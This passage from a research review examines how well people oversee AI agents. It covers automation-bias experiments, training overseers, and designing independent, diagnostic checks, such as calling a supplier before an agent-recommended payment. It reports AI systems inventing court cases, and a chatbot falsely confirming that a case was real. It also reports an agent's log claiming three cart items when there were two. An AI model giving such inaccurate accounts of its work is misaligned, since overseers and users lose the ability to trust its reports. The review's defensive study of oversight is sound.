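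These two experiments come close to the comparison that matters for overseers, but neither is a clean test of a verification procedure. The white paper describes a version of the training whose last step, "check", has people confirm that a request is genuine, usually by phone, before acting on it. If participants in the experiments learned a similar step, some of the benefit in the mock attacks could have come from checking outside the email. Such checking would not explain the better sorting of emails in Nguyen's test if students had only the emails to go on.

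### Games about false news

The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* teach players the techniques that people use to spread misinformation. This is a form of "inoculation", which exposes people to weak doses of manipulation so that they will resist it later. In most studies of these games, people rated true and false news items before and after playing, and a control group played an unrelated game. Players became better at rejecting the false items.

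Critics objected that these studies had not accounted for changes in how often players rejected true items, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data with a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every level of suspicion. The area under this curve measures sensitivity separately from the criterion. They found that the games made players more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

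Four research teams then repeated an experiment on *Bad News* with more true tweets than the original had used. Like the original, all four found that the game reduced belief in false tweets, but it reduced belief in true tweets as much or nearly as much. Indian players did tell true headlines from false ones better after the game than before, but they saw different headlines each time, so an easier second set could explain the gain.

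### Text and faces made by AI

Some people have learned to recognise AI-written text without any training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The five did better than most of the automatic detectors tested, even when the researchers had disguised the AI's text by paraphrasing or other methods. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features that are hard for automatic detectors to assess.

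This is a gain in sensitivity, because the articles included both human and AI writing and the five readers' combined vote was correct on nearly all of them. However, the vote overstates how accurate one reader is. If the readers had made their mistakes independently, each could have been wrong about 7% of the time and the vote would still have been this accurate.

The conditions for learning were unusually good. People who ask a chatbot for text know that it wrote the reply, so every reply is a labelled example of AI writing, and they may see thousands in a year. Whether the skill lasts is less clear, because the articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all released in 2024. Readers who keep using new models may learn to recognise their writing too, but a fixed list of words typical of AI text would go out of date.

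AI-made faces pose the same problem. Guides have told people to look for mismatched earrings, odd teeth or a warped background. These flaws came from particular generators, and developers have a strong incentive to remove them. A short course on such flaws could therefore work on images from one generator and fail on images from the next. To test this, a trial would need both real faces and images from a generator the course did not cover.

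Recognising that an AI wrote something is a different task from recognising that it is wrong. A clerk who checks an AI agent's summaries before payments go out already knows that the agent wrote them. Words typical of AI writing appear in both correct and mistaken summaries, so they cannot help the clerk decide which payment to stop.

### Practice, feedback and the strength of the cues

The table compares the five fields on practice and on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The last two columns are a rough judgement.

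| Field | Practice | Do valid cues last? | Do people soon learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport X-rays | About 9 hours over six months | Mostly | Yes, on practice images |
| Lie detection | A median of 30 minutes | Most are weak to begin with | Seldom |
| Phishing | Often under 10 seconds per lesson | Attackers can change them | Only after clicking on a simulated email |
| False news | One online game | They vary by topic and source | Seldom in daily life |
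| AI-written text | Regular use of language models | Until the models' style changes | Yes, for text they asked for |

Screeners practised far longer than people in the other training programmes, which complicates the comparison. Phishing lessons might work better if staff spent nine hours on them. In the lie-detection experiments, lessons helped on average only if they lasted more than 20 minutes.

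More practice cannot make up for weak cues. Police officers and others with years of experience are no better at detecting lies than the public. Telling people after each judgement whether they were right raised their accuracy only slightly, and most of that gain came from a single experiment.

### Which overseers could learn cues?

People who approve an agent's commands are perhaps the most like airport screeners. A command that deletes a whole folder or sends a password file to an outside address has a recognisable form, whichever model wrote it. Few users see enough dangerous commands at work to learn from them, but a company could have them practise on a mixture of safe and dangerous ones and tell them the answer after each. This practice would not prepare users to judge whether a task called for a particular command, so they would still need to compare the command with what they had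 asked the agent to do.

Developers who review an agent's code get quick feedback on some errors, because a program that crashes often does so within minutes. This can teach them where a particular agent tends to go wrong. They learn far less about silent defects, which cause no failed test or warning. If a defect surfaces months later, the developer may not remember what the code looked like when they approved it, and if it never surfaces, the approval seems correct.

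An accounts clerk is in a worse position, because approving a bad action produces no feedback until a supplier asks why the money has not arrived or an auditor finds a duplicate payment. The clerk may also never find out whether a rejected request was bad. Criminals can change how their forgeries look, so old forgeries are unreliable teaching material. The agent's own mistakes, such as matching an email to the wrong company number, may change less and so be easier to learn to recognize.

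People who rate outputs for RLHF have the least favourable conditions for learning to spot cues. They often do not find out which of their ratings were wrong, and training the model on those ratings can remove the cues they rely on.

A company that still wants to teach cues could copy the screeners' training. It would collect real outputs from the agent its staff oversee and establish which ones are wrong without relying on the cues. Staff would practise regularly on a mix of wrong and correct outputs and get the answer each time. The company would then test them on new outputs, count false alarms as well as misses, and repeat the test with fresh outputs whenever the developer updates the model.

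## Does telling people to verify make them verify?

Instead of teaching its staff cues of error, a company could give them a rule, such as to check every change of bank details. The rule takes a minute to explain, but an accounts clerk may not follow it, or may follow it and still miss the error. Experiments on automated aids have found both problems, first with students in simulators and more recently with people who check the work of AI systems.

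### Three ways of telling people to check

The closest test comes from a research programme that NASA funded in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka (1998) had 144 students fly a simple simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the students how to respond.

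The aid gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. It also failed to announce six real events. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right. They could therefore check an instruction just by looking at another part of the screen.

Each student or pair received one of three kinds of training.

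| Training | What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| Verification | They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | They must check every instruction; people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to commission and omission errors; and how to prevent both | 2.59 |

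Only the third kind of training made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 1.25 fewer wrong instructions than those with normal training, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but they still acted on 43% of the wrong instructions. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no measurable effect.

Simply ordering crews to verify may have reduced errors a little. The average fell from 3.84 to 3.31, but with about 32 crews for each kind of training, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about 1.5. Skitka reports that the fullest training also did significantly better than the order alone, but based on the published averages and standard deviations, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

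The experiment also doesn't show that knowing about automation bias works better than following a procedure. The students who learned about automation bias were also ordered to verify and given advice such as watching the gauges even when the aid is silent. Separating these effects would have required a group that heard about the errors but wasn't told to check.

None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. An earlier conference abstract, apparently about the same experiment, states that the training did reduce omission errors among students. The abstract is probably mistaken, because the NASA report and a later journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), both state that only commission errors fell, and the NASA report also gives the averages for commission errors.

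Omission errors may be harder to train away because nothing prompts people to check. A wrong instruction from the aid can at least prompt them to look at the gauges, but an event the aid misses cannot. Similarly, nothing prompts the clerk to look for an earlier payment that the agent's summary leaves out.

The students could notice these events when they had no aid. In a separate experiment with 80 students, Skitka found that those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100.

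The students with the aid estimated that it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Teaching overseers only that an AI agent can be wrong may therefore teach them something they already believe.

Working in pairs did not help either. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, although both members had been told to monitor the aircraft. People often put in less effort when they share a task, and the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do. A clerk's colleague who gives a second approval usually has other work too.

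### Skipped checks and empty checks

Skitka's students might have followed a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and still believed the aid. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of an aircraft's two engines to shut down. The students made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the two sources were.

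The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most chose whichever source was more reliable. Because students given both facts did not favour the computer, Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges. This evidence is indirect, since a written sentence about a gauge is much harder to overlook than the gauge itself.

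In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the researchers could see from the computer's record which ones each person had opened.

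The researchers trained the participants for several hours and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one. Of the 42 people who had the aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 people who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard.

Eleven of the 18 had followed their training and opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. But they spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the error slowed down when the numbers did not fit.

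In a second experiment with 88 people, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven people who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the reading on their screen had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

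Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar false memory among pilots who flew simulated flights with automated aids. When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

A clerk can make the same kind of empty check. Suppose the clerk calls the supplier, hears an account number, ticks the box for the call and approves the payment without noticing that the number differs from the one in the agent's request. The thief would still get the money, even though the company's records would show that the clerk had followed the procedure.

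People are also more likely to leave a check unfinished when it is complicated. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when the check involved two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to operate part of the system to see how it responded. Participants whose aid would carry out the repair by itself were particularly likely to skip operating the system. Similarly, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe earlier research in which people were more likely to trust an aid too much when its output was harder to verify.

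### Training with real failures

Warnings seem to work better when people have also seen the aid fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulator, and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter gave everyone feedback after each practice run, so these students learned of any fault they had missed.

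In the test, which began straight afterwards, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also looked at more of the system's readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice it), perhaps because the students with only a warning had by then experienced a failure too.

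These differences are large, but the groups were tiny. The 80% is eight people out of ten, and the 18% is two out of eleven.

The training also had a narrow effect. At the end of the test, the aid reported a real fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced missed faults in training did no better than the others. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the training included wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

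About 80% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check by not opening all the relevant readings. The other 20% had opened them all and still followed the aid. In the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, about half of those who accepted the wrong advice had completed the check. A company therefore cannot assume which problem, skipping part of the check or accepting wrong advice after completing it, is the main one among its own staff.

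In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half of the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Everyone had received the same warning beforehand, so the difference came from seeing the aid fail.

People who had seen the aid fail also checked more carefully in between, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept this up for the whole session, even as their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered. But the longest sessions included only about two hours of work with the aid, and neither study tested people again on a later day. The extra vigilance may not last.

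*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review that Manzey co-wrote two years earlier, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people still made errors after every kind of training. But the experiments also show that training can make those errors less common, and Manzey and colleagues suggest training people who work with automated aids by giving them practical experience of failures.

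### Checking the work of AI systems

The aids in these simulators were simple, and the students had to manage several tasks at once. In two recent experiments, people had a single output to check, with everything they needed on the page.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The page marked each of the five parts of the pupil's answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers only had to count the correct ones. The pupil deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

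In the harsh version, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade when they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points when they believed an AI system had. The gap would have been 3 points if nobody had changed the grade. Many teachers therefore left a plain error partly or wholly uncorrected, whether they thought a colleague or an AI system had made it.

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, or 0.3 points, based on a statistical model. The plain averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

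The experiment did not record whether teachers had counted the correct parts, so it cannot distinguish those who skipped the count from those who knew the right grade but stayed close to the suggested one. Teachers could probably work out the right grade, because the sum was easy and they corrected the same suggested grade further when they thought it came from a colleague. They may have corrected less because no real pupil's grade depended on the answer.

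Teachers who were younger, had more education or felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade. If this holds elsewhere, companies should not excuse their most technically confident staff from training. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training should show them when their judgement is likely to fail and build the habit of challenging AI. The team is developing such a course for teachers.

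Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to the clerk's. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and people had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and based the errors on ones language models had made.

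How often people caught an error depended heavily on what they needed to understand:

| Error in the figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke one of the rules for a valid figure | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. The same people caught most of the wrong digits, so the third result probably reflects a lack of understanding more than a failure to look. The result for one table with a correct figure also suggests a lack of understanding. Recognizing that the figure was correct required knowing two methods for counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

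Telling people to verify does not give them this kind of knowledge. A clerk might open the contract as the procedure requires, find the name of the person who requested the change, and not realise that the contract lets only the supplier's finance director change the account. More time would not necessarily help. In the study, people spent about 55 seconds on a table regardless of whether the figure was right or whether they judged it correctly.

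A small amount of extra work also affected their decisions. Some people who marked a figure as wrong then had to enter the correct one, while others could move on. Those who had to enter a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection theory, this means the extra step mostly shifted their criterion, which is how readily they rejected a figure. A payment system that requires one click to approve and a written explanation to reject could have the same effect on a clerk.

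In the study, the first three figures were all wrong for half of the people and all correct for the rest, but this made no difference to how well they checked the other seven. This seems to conflict with the simulator experiments, possibly because nobody told people in the study whether the first three were wrong. In the simulators, the experimenter reported missed faults or the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. An overseer who approves a bad output and never finds out has not experienced a failure the way the simulator participants did.

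Trials with trained professionals do not always show what the training achieved. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received flawed advice from a language model and others received error-free advice. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, so the trial can measure how much bad advice harms trained doctors' diagnostic reasoning. A trial would also need a group of untrained doctors to measure the benefit of the training.

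### Rewards and responsibility

A company might try to motivate overseers who know how to check but don't bother. Beck and colleagues offered half of the people in their study a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. The sum was small and most people could not win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better. But people who did not understand a table would still need to be taught how to interpret it.

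Making people accountable has had mixed results. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the researchers' demands for accountability did not significantly affect performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and naturally careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

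At least a week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes towards AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall. This could be a reason for employers to choose sceptical overseers, but it does not show that teaching scepticism would make other people more accurate.

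A manager who reminds clerks that they are responsible for every payment is therefore using a method that has not clearly worked in experiments. Responsibility may matter more when clerks have the time and authority to act on it, and can delay an urgent payment until the supplier answers the phone, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Teaching the check as a skill

In some lessons, students already practise checking. Sam Wineburg and colleagues have taught students lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar web page to find out elsewhere who is behind it, instead of judging the page by its appearance. The clerk's phone call follows the same principle, and a course could rehearse it using real requests, with a colleague playing the supplier.

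Such a course should include several kinds of failure, because practice with missed faults did not help students recognise wrong diagnoses. In one exercise, the agent might recommend accepting a forged change of bank details. In another, its summary might omit that the company had already paid the invoice. Clerks would need to get the answer after each exercise, as the screeners did in their training.

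Clerks also need to practise using the result of a check. For example, they could write down the account number the supplier reads out and compare it digit by digit with the one in the agent's request. This might prevent the kind of empty check that Manzey and colleagues observed, although they did not test this exercise. If a check depends on knowledge, such as who may change an account under the contract, the course has to teach that too.

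The company could then plant a few errors in the clerks' ordinary work, with a safeguard to keep money from leaving the account, and promptly tell them about any they miss. The simulator experiments give some reason to expect this to help, but they tested people within hours of a failure, and a clerk may go months without seeing a failure.

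## What makes a check independent of the output it tests?

A check is independent if it establishes the answer from a source or method that the agent's output did not supply or shape. A clerk who compares two account numbers digit by digit will still pay a thief if the thief supplied both. An overseer can make a check more independent by changing its source, method or order.

### The bank-details request, checked three ways

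An independent source is evidence that the agent did not supply. In the bank-details example, the email, the invoice and the agent's summary all depend on whoever sent the email, while the signed contract and the supplier's own staff do not. The phone number on file may not be independent, because agents can edit files. If a forged email last month asked the company to update the supplier's number, and the agent did so, a call to that number reaches the thief. The clerk should take the number from the signed contract or another document that the agent cannot change.

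An independent method reaches the answer in a way the agent did not. Suppose the agent found a purchase order that matches an invoice. A clerk who opens the same order and compares the same fields will probably agree with the agent, even if the company already paid the invoice last month. Listing every recent payment to the supplier is an independent method, and it would show the earlier payment.

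Independent order means the overseer writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's answer. For example, a clerk phones the supplier, asks it to read out its account number, writes the number down, and only then opens the agent's request. If the clerk instead reads out the agent's number and asks whether it is right, a busy person can easily say yes without checking.

A check can be independent in one way and not in another. A clerk who decides before reading the agent's summary can't be influenced by it, but if the clerk relies on the same forged email as the agent, both can make the same mistake.

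The check must also be diagnostic, meaning that its result would differ if the error were present. Suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and changed the account number on a genuine invoice. If the clerk rings and asks whether the supplier sent an invoice for £38,000, the supplier will truthfully say yes. The call-back protects against this fraud only if the clerk asks for the account number, because that is the detail the thief changed.

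### What people check when code looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded where people's checks of an agent's work fell short. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks. On two others, it made an obvious error, which failed the automated tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

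Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower checking catches more, because fixing a defect also takes time.

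Few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| How the check ended | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
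| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after producing evidence of it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

People fixed 26 of 35 defects when they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but only 2 of 36 when they didn't. Most failures therefore occurred when people had no such evidence to interpret.

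In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it either, although the requirements included cancellations. Testing a £50 charge and a £50 refund for the same member would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return £50.

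Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. Such a check meets none of the three criteria for independence, because the same agent reviews its own answer with the same understanding of the task. Others asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. This can work only if the person understands what the tests cover and leave out.

In the five tasks where people misread the evidence, they ran a suitable test but did not notice that its result was wrong. The students in the spacecraft simulator who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis made much the same mistake. Writing down the expected result before running a test could help, because a "£50" on the screen is harder to overlook when the person has already written "zero".

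Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had fared, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, but did not check more often. In both halves, about 92% of attempts went beyond the required tests. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

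An obvious failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already met an obvious failure in that half. In the spacecraft simulator, people who had seen the aid fail kept checking carefully for the whole session. These results are hard to reconcile. The simulator experiment was larger and is the stronger evidence, but a company still should not rely on seeing one failure to keep its overseers alert.

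### Following the agent's own path

Agents usually provide a record of what they did, and overseers naturally start there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well such records help people find errors. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

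In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary record of its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it; only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser showed two.

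The second study tested three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it to be wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only tentative.

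Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price at one of them. One participant complained that citations only let readers retrace the agent's steps: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong.

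| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24, calculated from the published figures) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

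The design of the new display helps explain this. The researchers added its marks and highlights by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. The display made the agent's evidence easier to read but added no new evidence. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

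### Doing part of the work twice

Repeating the work is the most direct way to get an answer that the first attempt did not influence, and researchers have measured its value in data entry. Someone who has typed figures from paper forms into a computer can check them visually by comparing the screen with the form. In double entry, someone types the figures a second time and the computer flags every mismatch, so the person doesn't have to notice the errors.

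Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or typing the data once with no check. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. All the students were trained in their method, so the visual checkers knew what to do.

In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again more accurate than visual checking or reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner. It was also slower, which is why many researchers do not use it.

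When students left an error after double entry, they had always made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes they introduced new errors in doing so. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. A clerk could make the same mistake: if the number the supplier read out differs from the agent's by one digit, the clerk may assume a mishearing and change the note to match. The clerk should check any mismatch with the supplier again.

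Copying figures suits this method unusually well, because there is one right answer and a computer can compare the two versions. An overseer who repeated everything an agent did would have little reason to use the agent, so the clerk can repeat only the parts where an error would be costly, such as the account number and the amount, and not the wording of the payment note.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

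Seeing an AI's answer can shift a person's own judgement towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people making pathology assessments moved them about halfway towards the AI's advice on average, and further under time pressure. Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's answer should prevent this, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, people working without it answered 49% correctly, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs were meant to make people think for themselves: people either answered before seeing the AI's answer, saw it only on request, or had to wait 30 seconds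 for it. Across these designs, people answered 27% of the same questions correctly.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result is not evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. People using the three designs were still far less accurate on these questions than people who never saw the AI's answer.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested only whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

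But the people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. At that point only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Many had written down a correct judgement and then abandoned it. A payment system could guard against this by saving the clerk's first answer and, if it differs from the agent's, holding the payment until someone rechecks the source.

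Deciding first also has a drawback when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI's assessment agreed with the statements, 35% of the people who judged before seeing it were right both times, compared with 63% of those who had seen it. Experts show a similar pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They spent no longer on each case.

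These results suggest that deciding first makes people rely less on the AI in general, with little sign that it helps them tell good advice from bad. For an overseer, the main benefit may be that disagreements with the AI show which of many routine requests need a closer look.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An agent's explanation can help with independent verification if it points to something the overseer can inspect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They give the example of a maze, where finding out whether there is a way through can take a long search. If the AI highlights a path, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But if the AI wrongly answers "no", there is no path to check, and a highlighted path that crosses a wall does not prove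 that the maze has no exit.

Most explanations in experiments show which words or numbers influenced the AI, which is little help in judging whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results.

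Links to sources are the most common explanation of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. But the list only helps if the sources exist and support the answer, and someone has to open them to find out.

Language models sometimes produce fake court cases with plausible names and dates. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research asked it whether one of the cases it had given him was real. The answer was yes, and his firm then filed a brief citing several cases that did not exist. Asking ChatGPT was not an independent check, because the answer came from the same source as the error.

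Looking up the case in a legal database or the court's own records would have shown within minutes that it was invented. But a real case may not support the point, so the lawyer must also read the relevant passage in the judgment itself, not in the AI's summary. A later court may have overruled the case, so the lawyer must search for later decisions too. To find important cases that the AI left out, the lawyer needs a separate search that starts from the legal question, because the other steps all start from cases the AI cited.

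People do not always think to check AI output. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist. The person said that discovering this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. A rule to look up every citation would apply whether or not the user had had such a shock.

### How to choose a diagnostic check

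An overseer can choose a check by naming a likely error and asking what result would reveal it. A check that would give the same result with or without the error cannot detect it.

| Likely error | A check that could pass anyway | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The new bank account belongs to a thief | The invoice matches a purchase order | The supplier, reached on an independent number, reads out its account number |
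| The company has already paid | The supplier confirms the account number | A list of recent payments to the supplier |
| The AI invented a court case | The AI confirms that the case is real | A search in a legal database |
| A real case does not support the point | The case is in the database | The relevant passage of the judgment |
| The code ignores refunds | The supplied example runs correctly | A charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero |
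| The code merges back-to-back classes into one | Two overlapping classes merge correctly | Two classes, one starting exactly when the other ends |

A short calculation shows how much the choice matters. The odds that a request is bad after it has passed a check are:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if bad) ÷ P(pass if good)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, and 98% of good requests pass whichever check the clerk uses. Matching each invoice to a purchase order lets through 95% of the bad requests, because forgers copy real orders. About 979 requests then pass, and 19 of them are bad, or 1.9%, which is barely below the original 2%. If calling the supplier lets through only 5% of the bad requests, about 961 pass and 1 of them is bad, or 0.1%.

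Naming the likely error is often the hard part. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 9 of 12 people fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only 1 of 12 fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both. One simple test reveals the second defect, but people have to think of trying back-to-back classes.

One way to make a check independent of the output is to find a case the available evidence has not tested, and test it. A participant whose code had to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters. The participant tried an input that did, and the code failed.

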